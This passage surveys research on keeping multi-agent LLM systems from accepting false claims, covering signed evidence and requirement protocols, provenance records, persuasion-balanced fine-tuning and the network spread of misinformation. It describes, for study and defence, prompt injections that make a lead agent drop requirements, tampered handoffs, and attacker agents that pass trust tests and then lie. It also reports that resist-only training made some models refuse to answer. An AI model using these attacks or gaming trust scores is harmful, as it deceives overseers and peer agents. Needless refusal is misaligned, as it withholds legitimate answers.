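Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages built from real tool runs. Of these, 712 were lies, including invented events, edited records, repeated messages and expired permissions. The table compares PCM with simulations of what other protocols let a receiver check.

| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted (of 712) | Honest messages accepted (of 83) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain A2A) | 712 | 83 |
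| A signed agent card | 712 | 83 |
| The sender's signature on each message, and whether it is a repeat | 682 | 83 |
| Whether the cited records are in a trusted log | 550 | 83 |
| Signed permission for a payment | 504 | 67 |
| PCM | 10 | 69 |

Signing every message stopped only 30 lies, all repeats of earlier messages. Checking the log but not what its records meant still let most lies through.

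PCM rejected 626 lies and marked another 76 as unproven. Those 76 are harmless only if the receiver treats an unproven claim as a hypothesis, as an evidence gate does. The ten lies it accepted all rested on genuine but outdated records. In five, the sender cited a passing test run from before a code change that made the tests fail. In the other five, the sender cited a file it had since overwritten. A receiver can avoid some of these errors by refusing evidence older than the last change to the code.

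PCM also marked 12 honest messages as unproven because the agent cited an approval without asking PCM to check that it covered the request. It rejected two more in which the agent truthfully claimed to have reached a server. The server had returned a "page not found" error, which the log recorded as a failed call.

These results probably make PCM look better than it is, because Ghosh designed both the protocol and the lies. In an earlier run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies, and Ghosh fixed the flaws behind 13 of them before the final test. The other protocols also serve different purposes. A signed payment permission, for instance, is not meant to show whether software tests passed.

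The overhead per message is small. A typical message with one claim is 4.2 to 6.1 kilobytes, which is 7 to 13 times the size of the same request without proof. Checking the message takes about a millisecond, though the sender may wait about a second for the log to cover its latest records. The evidence uses no tokens because a program reads it instead of the model. Setup is likely to take more effort, since the developer must route tool calls through the signer and protect its key. Anyone who stole that key could forge every kind of evidence.

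In the bug example, PCM could prove that the teammate's test command ran and succeeded, but not that the tests covered the disconnection or that the timeout caused it. PCM can therefore replace trust in some factual reports, but the receiver still has to judge the diagnosis.

### When the signed requirement is wrong

Chen and colleagues studied signatures on requirements that one agent passes to others. In their tasks, a lead agent read a request, such as one for access to a company's systems. The request contained two mandatory requirements among preferences and background text. The lead agent passed the requirements to two workers and to a "merger", which combined the workers' proposals into a final decision.

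The researchers compared several forms of handoff. In the simplest structured form, the lead agent listed the requirements and nobody checked the decision. In another, a language model checked the decision against the list. In the last two, each item combined an exact quote from the request with a condition that a program could test, and only one of the two lists was signed. If a check found a violation, the merger had one chance to fix it before the system refused to act.

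In the tampered runs, an intermediary weakened or removed a requirement before it reached the other agents. The table shows how often the system went ahead with a decision that broke one of the user's original requirements.

| Handoff | Qwen3-8B, no attack | Qwen3-8B, tampered | gpt-oss-20b, no attack | gpt-oss-20b, tampered | gemma-4-12b, no attack | gemma-4-12b, tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
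| Structured list, no check | 56.2% | 91.7% | 2.8% | 83.3% | 8.3% | 100% |
| Structured list, language-model checker | 18.8% | 52.1% | 0% | 83.3% | 5.6% | 94.4% |
| Unsigned list, checked by a program | 14.6% | 79.2% | 11.1% | 50.0% | 16.7% | 91.7% |
| Signed list, checked by a program | 14.6% | 0% | 11.1% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row follow from how signatures work. The program detected every altered list and the system refused to act, so it completed none of the tampered tasks. Without a signature, both kinds of checker often approved bad decisions because they compared those decisions with the forged requirement.

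Without tampering, the signature made no difference to safety. The improvement for Qwen3-8B came from the program's check, mostly through refusals. With the signed list, the system refused to act in 39.6% of these runs and made the same share of correct decisions as with no check, 43.8%. The other two models already rarely broke requirements, and the signed list made them less useful. Their share of correct decisions fell from 97.2% to 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b, partly because it often failed to produce a usable list, and from 91.7% to 77.8% for gemma-4-12b.

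Chen and colleagues also had a program and a language model check the same decisions by Qwen3-8B, in runs where someone had planted false instructions for a worker or the merger. Of 61 decisions that broke a requirement, the program caught 78.7% and the language model 59.0%. The program also raised far fewer false alarms than the language model in runs without an attack. A stronger language model might have done better.

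The program missed some violations because the lead agent had extracted the requirements incorrectly. For example, the lead agent might leave out an exception and still sign the list. Every later agent then received the wrong requirement unchanged, and the program enforced it. When the researchers gave the Qwen3-8B system a correct signed list, it never broke a requirement in any condition they tested.

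An attacker can exploit this weakness by adding one line to the request before the lead agent reads it, telling the agent to drop or change a requirement. When researchers tested this with signed lists, unsafe decisions rose from 14.6% to 37.5% for Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b and from 16.7% to 97.2% for gemma-4-12b. Under attack, all of these unsafe decisions came from lists that were already wrong when the system signed them. In a 12-task test of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the rate rose from 8.3% to 75.0%. Requiring an exact quote didn't prevent the attack, because the added line was part of the text the agent received.

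The researchers then designed checks to run before signing, including one for mandatory sentences missing from the list. On the recorded runs of the three main models, these checks blocked every unsafe decision caused by the added line. They also refused 45.8% of ordinary requests for Qwen3-8B, 11.1% for gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% for gemma-4-12b. Many of those requests would have failed anyway, so correct decisions fell by only 8.3, 2.8 and 0 percentage points, respectively. These results are a best case because the researchers took some of the checks' key phrases from the attacks.

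### What existing systems record

A signed list shows what the lead agent passed on, but not how it arrived at each item. A developer needs a record of the agent's work to see that. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on such records. Together, these records can cover searches, retrieved documents, tool calls and their results, memory, messages between agents and claims made along the way. Most systems focus on one part. Citation tools link claims to sources, monitoring tools log events, and some security tools follow untrusted data through a run.

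The survey distinguishes what influenced a decision from what supports it. A log may show that an agent read the teammate's message before blaming the timeout. That makes the message an influence, but it supports the diagnosis only if it contains evidence that the timeout was the cause. Similarly, a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it.

In their survey, Wang and colleagues found that few systems record detailed provenance and use it for several purposes, such as checking claims and tracing failures. None of the benchmarks they cataloged tests the whole chain from source to final action, and few works report protecting their records against tampering. They searched by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed some works. PCM, which has a tamper-evident log, appeared four months after the survey.

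### Five messages from one source

Records of origin can help an agent avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose five teammates say that the timeout is to blame, and each would be right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent and the diagnosis is initially as likely to be right as wrong, the log-odds rule gives it a 98.6% chance of being right. If four of them only repeated the first, the chance is 70%. If the five messages come from two independent investigations, it is 84.5%.

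Signatures alone don't distinguish these cases, because five agents can each put a valid signature on the same rumor. The receiver also needs to know what each message was based on. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) shows how to record this for an agent's memory. Each signed entry lists the earlier entries it came from, with an estimate of how strongly each influenced it. If messages carried similar lists, a receiver could trace each message to its origin, group those that share an origin, and give each group a single weight.

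Ouyang and Hou designed the lists to stop untrusted information from triggering dangerous actions. An agent might read a malicious web page, summarize it and sign the summary with its own key, which would hide where the information came from. In scripted tests, signatures alone stopped one of three kinds of attack, and adding the lists stopped all three. These tests don't show how much the lists would improve a group's accuracy.

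PCM partly guards against double counting, because an agent can attach only records of its own work. A teammate that repeats "the tests passed" has no test run to cite, so its claim stays unproven. But if five agents fetch the same web page, all five can prove that they reached it, and the receiver has to notice that the address is the same to avoid counting the page five times.

Grouping messages too readily would discard useful checks. A teammate may hear the diagnosis, open the server log itself and find the zero timeout there. Its message then has two origins, the first teammate's claim and the log, so a receiver that treated it as a copy would ignore a real confirmation. The record should therefore include the tool call that opened the log.

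A system can mistake a copied claim for new evidence if it loses track of the source. In one of Ouyang and Hou's simulations, the estimated influence started at 0.9 and fell by 30% with each further step, reaching 0.22 at the fifth. A system that ignored links weaker than 0.3 would lose the source there and count the claim as new. Two agents running on the same model may also make the same mistake separately. Provenance can't reveal this, because neither agent copied the mistake from anything in the record.

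## Fine-tuning models to resist bad persuasion and accept good

Signatures, logs and source lists give an agent better information about a claim, but the model still has to decide whether to change its answer. A developer who can change the model's weights can train it directly to make that decision. Rewarding the model only for resisting wrong answers would teach it to resist correct ones too, so the training has to include good arguments as well as bad ones.

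### Turning conversations into training pairs

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, introduced this idea as Persuasion-Balanced Training (PBT). They had two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, discuss trivia questions with known answers. Each model first answered alone, because otherwise the second usually copied the first, even when it would have answered differently by itself.

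The models then took turns as persuader and listener. The persuader wrote separate replies appealing to logic, to emotion and to its own credibility. The listener wrote two replies, one under instructions to be accepting and the other to resist. Each reply started its own branch, so a single question produced a tree of possible conversations. A branch ended when the models agreed or after four turns.

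The researchers gave each reply y a score:

s(y) = correct(y) + the sum of s over all direct replies to y

Here correct(y) is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 otherwise. In the paper's example, the right answer is Shirley Bassey and the other agent suggests Paul McCartney. The reply "I disagree, it's definitely Shirley Bassey" is right and leads to two more right answers, so it scores 3. A reply that agreed with the suggestion and led only to wrong answers would score 0.

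Each training pair consists of two replies to the same message, with the higher-scoring reply treated as the better one. A separate model filters out pairs in which both replies give the same answer. The better reply usually rejects the message if the agent was already right and accepts it if the agent was wrong. A reply that only says "I disagree" can also score higher if correct answers follow it.

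Because the score is a sum, a right answer that immediately ends the argument earns only one point, while a reply that prolongs it can earn several. That may partly explain why pairs rewarding resistance outnumbered pairs rewarding acceptance. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues dropped the extra resistance pairs to balance the two kinds. They then fine-tuned each model on the better replies and applied DPO to the pairs. For comparison, they also trained some versions on only the resistance pairs and others on only the acceptance pairs.

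### One direction or both

The main test used new trivia conversations. In half, the agent's current answer was right and the other agent argued for a wrong one, while in the other half the current answer was wrong and the other agent offered the right one. The first two columns of results only roughly measure resistance and receptivity, because the current answer came from a prepared conversation and was not always the tested model's own.

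| Training | Right answers kept, Llama-3.1-70B | Wrong answers corrected, Llama-3.1-70B | Overall, Llama-3.1-70B | Overall, Llama-3.1-8B | Overall, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% | 43.2% | 45.4% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% | 42.5% | 41.7% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| Both (PBT) | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% | 61.0% | 56.1% |

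Balanced training made the 70B model better at both resisting bad persuasion and accepting good persuasion, which greater caution alone could not do. If each right answer the model abandoned is counted as a wrong answer it accepted, its d′, a measure of how well it distinguishes good persuasion from bad, rose from about 0.4 to 1.3. Models about a tenth of its size generated the training conversations, so a developer may not need an expensive model to write them.

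As expected, resist-only training made the two smaller models keep more of their right answers and correct fewer of their wrong ones. Mistral-7B, for example, kept 64.7% of its right answers instead of 25.3%, but corrected only 22.4% of its wrong ones instead of 65.6%. The 70B model's result of 32.2% is harder to interpret, because it kept slightly fewer right answers than before training. Results varied widely between training runs, and in some runs the model learned to refuse to answer questions, so part of its poor score is due to failed training rather than greater resistance to persuasion.

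A test of resistance alone can miss this damage. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues answered the untrained 70B model with "I don't think so. Are you sure?", its accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. The resist-only version lost only 0.4 points under the same challenge, but it started at 43.9%. The balanced version scored 73.2% before the challenge and 73.4% after.

Resist-only training worked better than balanced training against pure misinformation. On a benchmark where an adversary argues for false answers over several rounds, the 70B model adopted 60.8% of them before training, 15.1% after resist-only training and 22.7% after balanced training. Resist-only training might therefore be better for an agent that hears only from attackers, provided that it doesn't stop the agent from answering.

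### When a strong agent works with a weak one

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also paired the 70B model with an untrained Llama-3.1-8B and let them discuss 1,000 trivia questions. When both models were untrained, the pair's accuracy was 8.7 points lower if the 70B model spoke first than if the 8B model did. Both models wrote their opening answers alone, so the one that spoke first was also the first to read and react to its partner's answer. When the 70B model went first, it often gave up its better answer before the 8B model could adopt it.

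Balanced training of the 70B model raised the pair's average accuracy from 71.7% to about 74% and made speaking order matter much less. When the trained model spoke first, its final accuracy was only 2.1 points below its solo score. Accept-only training left a larger gap between the two speaking orders. Resist-only training made the 70B model weaker than its 8B partner, and it consistently lowered that partner's accuracy because it disagreed with everything and sometimes refused to answer.

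Much of the benefit came from avoiding the drop in accuracy when the stronger model went first. On StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions that need several steps of reasoning, the untrained pair scored 78.5% when the 8B model went first and 73.2% when the 70B model did. With the trained 70B model, the pair scored 77.7% and 78.5% in those same orders. A developer who knew which agent was stronger could have had almost the same result by letting the weaker one go first. That is impractical when different agents are stronger on different questions, and with the training the developer doesn't need to choose an order.

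### What makes the trained model change its answer

To find out when a trained model gives way, the researchers looked at turns where Llama-3.1-8B with PBT either kept its exact answer or adopted the other agent's. They tried to predict its choice from six features:

- how much its answers varied over 20 attempts
- the probability it gave to its own answer
- the probability it gave to the other agent's answer
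- how confident its own previous message sounded
- how confident the other agent's message sounded
- whether the other agent was right

These features predicted the choice 96.4% of the time, and the two probabilities alone did so 95.9% of the time. No other feature had a significant effect. The two probabilities had equal and opposite weights, so in practice the model switches when the other agent's answer looks more likely than its own.

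An advantage of this rule is that a confident tone doesn't seem to sway the model. The rule also explains how a model can benefit from an answer it failed to produce, since it may recognize the right name once someone says it. But the rule depends on the model's sense of what is likely, so a model that finds a falsehood more plausible than the truth will adopt the falsehood and reject the correction.

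In the bug example, suppose a teammate has read the server log and correctly reports a timeout of zero. If the model assigns a higher probability to a crash in the saving code, the rule favors that diagnosis over the teammate's. Better judgment about trivia won't necessarily help with such reports, because the answer depends on evidence the model hasn't seen. The analysis also covers only the trained 8B model, so it doesn't show that training created the tendency.

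### Three appeals in a row

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) tested models under more sustained pressure in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*. Their benchmark, DuET-PD, has 1,300 multiple-choice knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro and 946 multiple-choice safety questions from SALAD-Bench. Each safety question has one safe option, and the others are harmful.

The model first answers alone. If it is right, the persuader argues for a plausible wrong option, and if it is wrong, the persuader argues for the right one. After each of the persuader's three appeals, the researchers ask the original question again. They leave the repeated question and the model's answer out of the conversation so the model can't treat them as part of the argument.

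The persuader speaks as a user rather than as another agent. Developers train models to help users, so a model may defer to the persuader more than it would to a peer. The results apply most directly to systems that pass peer messages to a model as if a user had written them.

Before any mitigation, the smaller models accepted almost any persuasion, good or bad. On knowledge questions, Llama-3.1-8B accepted 98.7% of corrections but also gave up 96.7% of its right answers. GPT-4o accepted 85.3% of corrections and gave up 51.1% of its right answers. On safety questions, GPT-4o changed its answers much less often, accepting only 26.3% of corrections and giving up 12.5% of its right answers. A model that behaves this way needs training to accept good advice more than it needs training to resist bad advice.

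Tan and colleagues warn of growing sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, because newer open models gave up more right answers on safety questions than their predecessors did. The rate rose from 44.1% for Qwen2-7B to 75.1% for Qwen2.5-7B, for example. But the newer Qwen model also accepted 65.8% of corrections, up from 32.8%, and two versions of Mistral-7B differed in the same way. These models changed their answers more readily in general. Only the newer Llama model both gave up more right answers and accepted fewer corrections.

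### Reasons, authority and repetition

Each persuader used one of seven styles. In the simplest, it stated the answer three times. In the others, it added evidence, logic, an expert's or institution's endorsement, or an appeal to positive or negative emotion. The table shows the share of answers that had changed after three appeals, for some of the styles.

| Style | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, corrections accepted | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, right answers lost | Seven open models, corrections accepted | Seven open models, right answers lost |
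|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 78.1% | 32.2% | 84.4% | 76.0% |
| Evidence | 85.8% | 40.9% | 82.7% | 74.0% |
| Logic | 85.4% | 40.3% | 83.7% | 73.4% |
| Institution's endorsement | 84.2% | 40.2% | 83.4% | 76.0% |
| Negative emotion | 80.9% | 34.7% | 81.2% | 65.9% |

The open models changed their answers even without being given reasons, and emotional appeals even led them to keep more right answers. The two GPT models responded to reasons, but adding evidence helped wrong answers (up 8.7 points) at least as much as right ones (up 7.7). GPT-4o-mini wrote the appeals for both sides and could make either sound well supported. An agent that accepts text resembling evidence without checking it is therefore about as easy to mislead as to correct.

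### Training on both kinds of appeal

Tan and colleagues tried three remedies on Llama-3.1-8B. The first was a prompt telling the model to weigh all evidence carefully, accept correct information and not be swayed by information that might be wrong. The other two used DPO. GPT-4o-mini wrote ideal responses that rejected the misleading appeals and agreed with the corrective ones. The training favored these responses over the model's original ones, and favored the right answer afterward.

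The resist-only version was trained on about 24,500 pairs based on misleading appeals. The balanced version, which Tan and colleagues call Holistic DPO, added about 22,700 pairs based on corrective appeals. Both also included a small set of pairs that rewarded correct first answers.

The next table shows results on questions held out from training. The fifth column is accuracy calculated from the other figures, assuming the persuader always disagrees with the model and is right whenever the model is wrong. The d′ values are also calculated from those figures.

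| Version | Right at first | Right answers lost | Corrections accepted | Right at the end | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, untrained | 37.4% | 96.7% | 98.7% | 63.1% | 0.4 |
| Knowledge, cautious prompt | 37.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 63.7% | 0.6 |
| Knowledge, resist only | 36.5% | 6.6% | 14.4% | 43.2% | 0.4 |
| Knowledge, balanced | 37.5% | 73.5% | 89.4% | 65.8% | 0.6 |
| Safety, untrained | 72.0% | 94.2% | 71.7% | 24.2% | −1.0 |
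| Safety, cautious prompt | 72.0% | 81.1% | 87.3% | 38.1% | 0.3 |
| Safety, resist only | 90.0% | 0.67% | 1.22% | 89.6% | 0.2 |
| Safety, balanced | 89.0% | 14.0% | 70.3% | 84.3% | 1.6 |

On safety questions, resist-only training made the model almost impossible to persuade. Balanced training let it keep 86% of its right answers and still accept most corrections. The cautious prompt also improved both rates there, but the model still gave up four out of five right answers.

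The resist-only version still ends with slightly higher accuracy on safety questions, because after training it had few mistakes left to correct. It initially answered only 47 of the 472 test questions wrong, so its 1.22% correction rate amounts to 4 accepted corrections in 329 conversations. Rejecting corrections does little harm when a model is already right about 90% of the time. On knowledge questions, where the model was wrong more often than right, rejecting them left it about 20 points behind the untrained version.

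Balanced training improved judgment much less on knowledge questions, where the model still gave up 73.5% of its right answers. This is probably because the safe option in a safety question has recognizable features, such as declining to help with something harmful. A model can learn to prefer that option, as the rise in first-answer accuracy from 72% to 89% suggests, and then use the preference to judge an appeal. Right answers in chemistry and law don't share such features. A model that answers only 37% of the questions correctly often can't tell which side is right, and DPO on about a thousand questions is unlikely to teach it what it doesn't know. This fits the finding that a model trained with PBT switches to whichever answer seems more likely to it.

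The amount of training data mattered as well as its balance. Tan and colleagues also trained a version on a fifth of the resist-only data, about 5,400 pairs. On knowledge questions, it lost 72.1% of its right answers and accepted 92.3% of corrections, slightly better on both counts than the balanced version, which was trained on nine times as much data. On safety questions, it lost 13.6% and accepted 64.8%, close to the balanced version's results.

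With more resist-only data, receptivity on safety questions fell sharply, to 10.4% with two fifths of the data and 3.8% with three fifths. With the balanced data, it fell much more gradually, from 86.4% with a fifth of the data to 70.3% with all of it. The corrective examples therefore seem to work partly as a safeguard against training for too long. A developer without them could stop early, but would need to measure receptivity during training to know when.

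### Training among simulated peers

In the KAIROS benchmark, the other speakers are peers, and the model also sees a history of earlier quiz rounds. Song and colleagues build each test around the answer the model gives alone and the wrong options it finds plausible. Each simulated peer is randomly assigned to repeat the model's answer, to back the most plausible wrong alternative, or to give the right answer if the model was wrong and an implausible wrong answer if the model was right.

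The peers' histories in KAIROS show how often each peer agreed with the model in earlier rounds, not how often it was right. A peer that had made all the same mistakes as the model would have a perfect score. KAIROS therefore doesn't test the skill that Zhou and colleagues trained, which is using peers' histories to find the accurate peer. The first version, from 2025, calls the histories a measure of "trust". The final version calls this "rapport", which is a better name.

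The peers' current behavior doesn't depend on their histories, so the best policy is to ignore the histories. Qwen2.5-14B didn't ignore them, and past agreement hurt it much more than it helped. As past agreement rose from 0% to 100%, the share of right answers the model kept against implausible opposition fell from 73.6% to 51.2%, while the share of mistakes it corrected when peers offered the right answer rose only from 67.1% to 72.5%.

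Song and colleagues compared several remedies. One prompt told the model to be confident and judge its peers critically, and another asked it to reflect on its answer and revise it. They also tried GRPO and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate correct responses. Both training methods used 10,000 examples from datasets not used in the test.

The first version covered five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Average accuracy among peers was 44.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 48.2% with the reflection prompt, 52.4% with the confidence prompt and 60.7% with the best form of GRPO.

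Supervised fine-tuning mostly taught the models to follow their peers, raising receptivity by 6.6 points but cutting resistance by 16.3. After this training, the smallest Llama model corrected 94.5% of its mistakes when peers offered the right answer, up from 44.1%, but models trained this way could do worse than before when peers backed a plausible wrong answer. GRPO improved receptivity and kept resistance within a point of its original level. Because GRPO rewards the final answer, a model can't succeed by copying a response format and has to find a way of reasoning that works.

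GRPO worked best when training included peers, let the model reason freely and rewarded only a correct final answer. Rewarding the model for arguing with itself in several voices brought no improvement. Training only on questions that the model had first answered wrongly lowered its accuracy among peers by up to 15%, perhaps because it never had to defend a right answer.

### How the conclusion changed

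The versions of the KAIROS paper differ on how GRPO affects *robustness*, the relative change in a model's accuracy when peers are present. In the first version, the abstract reports that the best training gives the highest accuracy but makes models less robust than before, while the results section reports that the same training leaves robustness roughly unchanged.

The final version, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models* (Song et al., ICLR 2026), focuses on model size. It concludes that larger models resist social influence better than smaller ones and benefit from prompts, and that carefully configured GRPO makes smaller models more accurate and robust.

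Larger models account for part of the change. Among models of up to 32 billion parameters, the prompt to be confident and critical increased the average loss of accuracy from peers from 5.65% to 11.25%. Among larger models, it turned a 3.64% loss into a 0.12% gain. A developer can therefore try a prompt first on a large model, but will probably need to train a small one.

Even the best GRPO configuration was less accurate with peers than alone in this test, averaging 60.7% with them and 65.6% without. This is partly because each simulated peer gives the right answer only about a third of the time. An agent with more accurate peers would have more to gain from listening to them.

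### Newer models and accidental damage

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024, and current ones may start with a very different balance of gullibility and stubbornness. Some later work trains newer models, including the Qwen3 models that Zhou and colleagues taught to use peer histories, but it doesn't repeat the comparison between one-sided and balanced training. The exact percentages above are a poor guide to what a developer would gain today. The risk of one-sided training is more likely to carry over, because any model can earn a reward for resistance by never changing its answer.

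Some 2026 work still trains models only to resist persuasion. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) fine-tuned six models on 400 examples each to recognize and resist rhetorical tactics. GPT-4o-mini's robustness rose from 60.1% to 98.6% in one set of tests and from 46.0% to 98.7% in another. But a prompt alone raised it to 95.0% and 90.3%, and for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-7B the prompt worked better than fine-tuning. Developers should therefore compare any training with a good prompt, and test both on corrections as well as attacks.

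*Pigeonholing* (2026) trained models on invented chat histories that contained mistakes, and the models became better at recovering from mistakes made earlier in a conversation. This training could help an agent that has already accepted a peer's error, though the study concerns errors by users and by the model itself.

Fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose can also destroy a model's resistance to persuasion. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) describes a game in which one agent tries to persuade another to give away some of its money. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 8,000 ordinary persuasive dialogues, as a company building a sales or fundraising assistant might. None of the dialogues were adversarial, and the training did not target refusal.

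When holding the money, the original model gave away 12.4% of it and won 90.0% of its games, while the fine-tuned model gave away 83.5% and won 14.3%. The fine-tuned model conceded $28.50 on average in its first turn, while the original had conceded only $3.50 by the end of its second. A version of DeepSeek-R1 with the same training gave away 43.0%, the second-highest share among the 15 agents tested. The researchers say the training dialogues contain no refusals, so the model may have learned that when one side asks, the other agrees.

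The result suggests that developers can't assume a model will keep its skepticism through later training, although giving away money is not the same as accepting a false claim. Developers could catch any damage before other agents depend on the model by measuring resistance and receptivity again after every fine-tuning run, whatever its purpose.

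## Limiting the spread of false claims through a network

Training and prompts change how an agent judges the messages it receives, but in a larger system that agent also passes on the claims it accepts. If one agent misdiagnoses a timeout and convinces two teammates, they may repeat the diagnosis to agents that never heard from the first. A developer can limit this spread by changing which agents receive each other's messages and how much weight each message is given.

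### When a claim spreads and when it dies out

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its *reproduction number* (R₀), the average number of people each infected person infects. For a claim, R₀ is the average number of agents each convinced agent convinces.

An agent that starts with a false claim convinces R₀ others on average, those agents convince R₀² more in total, and so on. When R₀ is below one, each wave is smaller than the last and the claim dies out. The total number of convinced agents, including the first, then averages 1 / (1 − R₀), which is 2 if R₀ is 0.5 and 5 if R₀ is 0.8. When R₀ is above one, the waves tend to grow until few unconvinced agents are left.

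R₀ is roughly the number of agents that hear a claim from each convinced agent, multiplied by the share that adopt it. Suppose agents adopt 40% of the true claims they hear and 20% of the false ones.

| Listeners per agent | R₀ of a true claim | R₀ of a false claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Both die out |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | Only the true claim spreads |
| 6 | 2.4 | 1.2 | Both spread |

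Cutting links can stop false claims while letting true ones spread, but only if the agents already adopt true claims more often than false ones. If they adopted both equally often, any network that stopped the false claims would stop the true ones too.

### One agent that never moves

The reproduction number treats each agent as either convinced or not. In a debate, agents hear several peers at once, hear them again every round and may be only partly convinced. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a model of such discussions among people in 1990. Each participant mixes its neighbors' views with its own starting view:

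new view = γ × starting view + (1 − γ) × [α × current view + (1 − α) × weighted average of neighbors' views]

Here, a view is the probability an agent assigns to a claim. The number γ measures the agent's stubbornness, or attachment to its initial view, and α measures its reluctance to move from its current view. The weights in the average add up to 1 and represent how much the agent trusts each neighbor.

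Suppose three agents all hear one another and α is zero. One agent is wrongly certain that the timeout is to blame and never changes its view. The other two start with 0% belief in this false claim and give equal weight to each of their two peers. If they have no attachment to their starting views, their belief rises to 50%, then 75%, then 87.5%, and approaches 100%.

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) show in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* that in any connected group, a single agent that never changes its view eventually persuades all agents that have no attachment to their own starting views, however little they trust it. If the two agents in the example gave it a weight of only 1%, they would still reach 50% belief, but after 69 rounds instead of one.

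Some stubbornness prevents the complete takeover. If γ is 0.2, the two agents' belief rises to 40%, 56% and 62.4% and settles at 67%. If γ is 0.5, it settles at 33%. In general, if the unmoving agent has weight w, the others settle at

(1 − γ)w / [1 − (1 − γ)(1 − w)]

Trust now affects the agents' final belief as well as how fast they reach it. With γ at 0.2, lowering w from 50% to 20% reduces that belief from 67% to 44%.

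But stubbornness weakens the unmoving agent's influence just as much when that agent is right. If the timeout really were to blame, a γ of 0.5 would leave the other two only a third convinced of it. Raising γ makes agents more cautious but no better at telling true claims from false ones.

The unmoving agent's position also matters. In a *star* network, one central agent exchanges messages with all the others, which hear only from it, as subagents do from a lead agent. The table extends the worked case to larger groups, with γ at 0.2 and equal trust in every neighbor. The last column shows how often honest agents gave up a right answer in Abedini and colleagues' tests on groups of six language-model agents, one of which was told to keep defending a wrong answer. It covers only questions that the honest agents all ended up answering correctly when no attacker was present.

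| Position of the unmoving agent | Others' final belief, 6 agents | Others' final belief, 12 agents | Right answers lost, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center of a star | 80% | 80% | 65% |
| Anywhere, if everyone hears everyone | 44% | 27% | 33% |
| Edge of a star | 28% | 14% | 24% |

The calculated beliefs and the measured losses rank the positions in the same order, although they are different quantities. Adding honest agents dilutes the unmoving agent's influence unless it sits at the center, where it is the only agent the others hear from. A developer with only one good verifier should probably have it check what the lead agent sends out.

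### What trust weights recover

Abedini and colleagues tested how well the Friedkin-Johnsen model fits real discussions by running groups of four to eight agents on six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The agents discussed commonsense questions and choices between software tools for ten rounds. After each round, every agent reported the probability it gave to each answer. The agents never saw the formula, and the researchers fitted its parameters to the reported probabilities afterward.

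The fitted model explained 85% to 98% of the variation in the reported probabilities, depending on the language model and the task. When the researchers fitted it only on rounds up to the seventh, it explained 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three. However, views usually settle within ten rounds, so predicting no change after the seventh might also do well.

Three defenses follow from the formula, and each generally reduced the loss of right answers. Increasing the group from four agents to eight helped least when the attacker was at the center. Prompts that made honest agents more stubborn and more persuasive helped most models, but barely helped the smallest, Ministral-3-14B.

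The remaining defense was to lower trust in the attacker. The system's owner gave the agents questions with known answers, turned each agent's results into a trust score, and attached the score to its messages. Receivers were prompted to follow high-scoring agents rather than a simple majority. In one version, the owner set the scores from ten test questions before the task began and froze them. In another, every agent started with the same score, and the owner updated the scores on a random fifth of the questions.

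The table shows the share of right answers that honest agents lost. In the last two columns, the attacker answered the test questions correctly and attacked only afterward.

| Model | No scores | Updated scores | Frozen scores | Frozen, attacker passes test | Tested and then updated, attacker passes test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
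| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

When the attacker always lied, frozen scores removed at least half of the losses on every model. Updated scores did almost as well on three models but made MiniMax-M2.5 slightly worse. When the attacker had earned a high score, frozen scores did far more harm than no scores, because the prompt told the other agents to follow any agent with a high score. Updating the scores undid much of this harm, but three of the five models still lost more right answers than they had without scores.

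The attacker in these columns knew when the test took place, which Abedini and colleagues call the worst case. Their measure also counts only right answers lost, so it doesn't show whether agents that followed the scores became worse at accepting a correction from a low-scoring peer.

### How the shape of the network changes the spread

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) applied the reproduction number to six agents that answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max each ran two of the agents. A program split every answer into single claims and checked them.

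Jamshidi's defense lowers an agent's trust weight as its share of false claims rises, checks claims with an external verifier, and temporarily disables an agent if more than 20% of its claims are false. With all three measures, R₀ fell from 1.08 to 0.81, the share of false claims fell from 11.8% to 7.2%, and accuracy rose from 81.2% to 86.7%.

The results also depended on the shape of the network. In a ring, each agent communicates only with those next to it. In a *scale-free* network, a few hubs have many links and the other agents have few. The table shows runs under attack.

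| Network | R₀, no defense | R₀, defense | False claims, no defense | False claims, defense | Accuracy, no defense | Accuracy, defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.86 | 0.61 | 9.1% | 5.2% | 84.2% | 88.1% |
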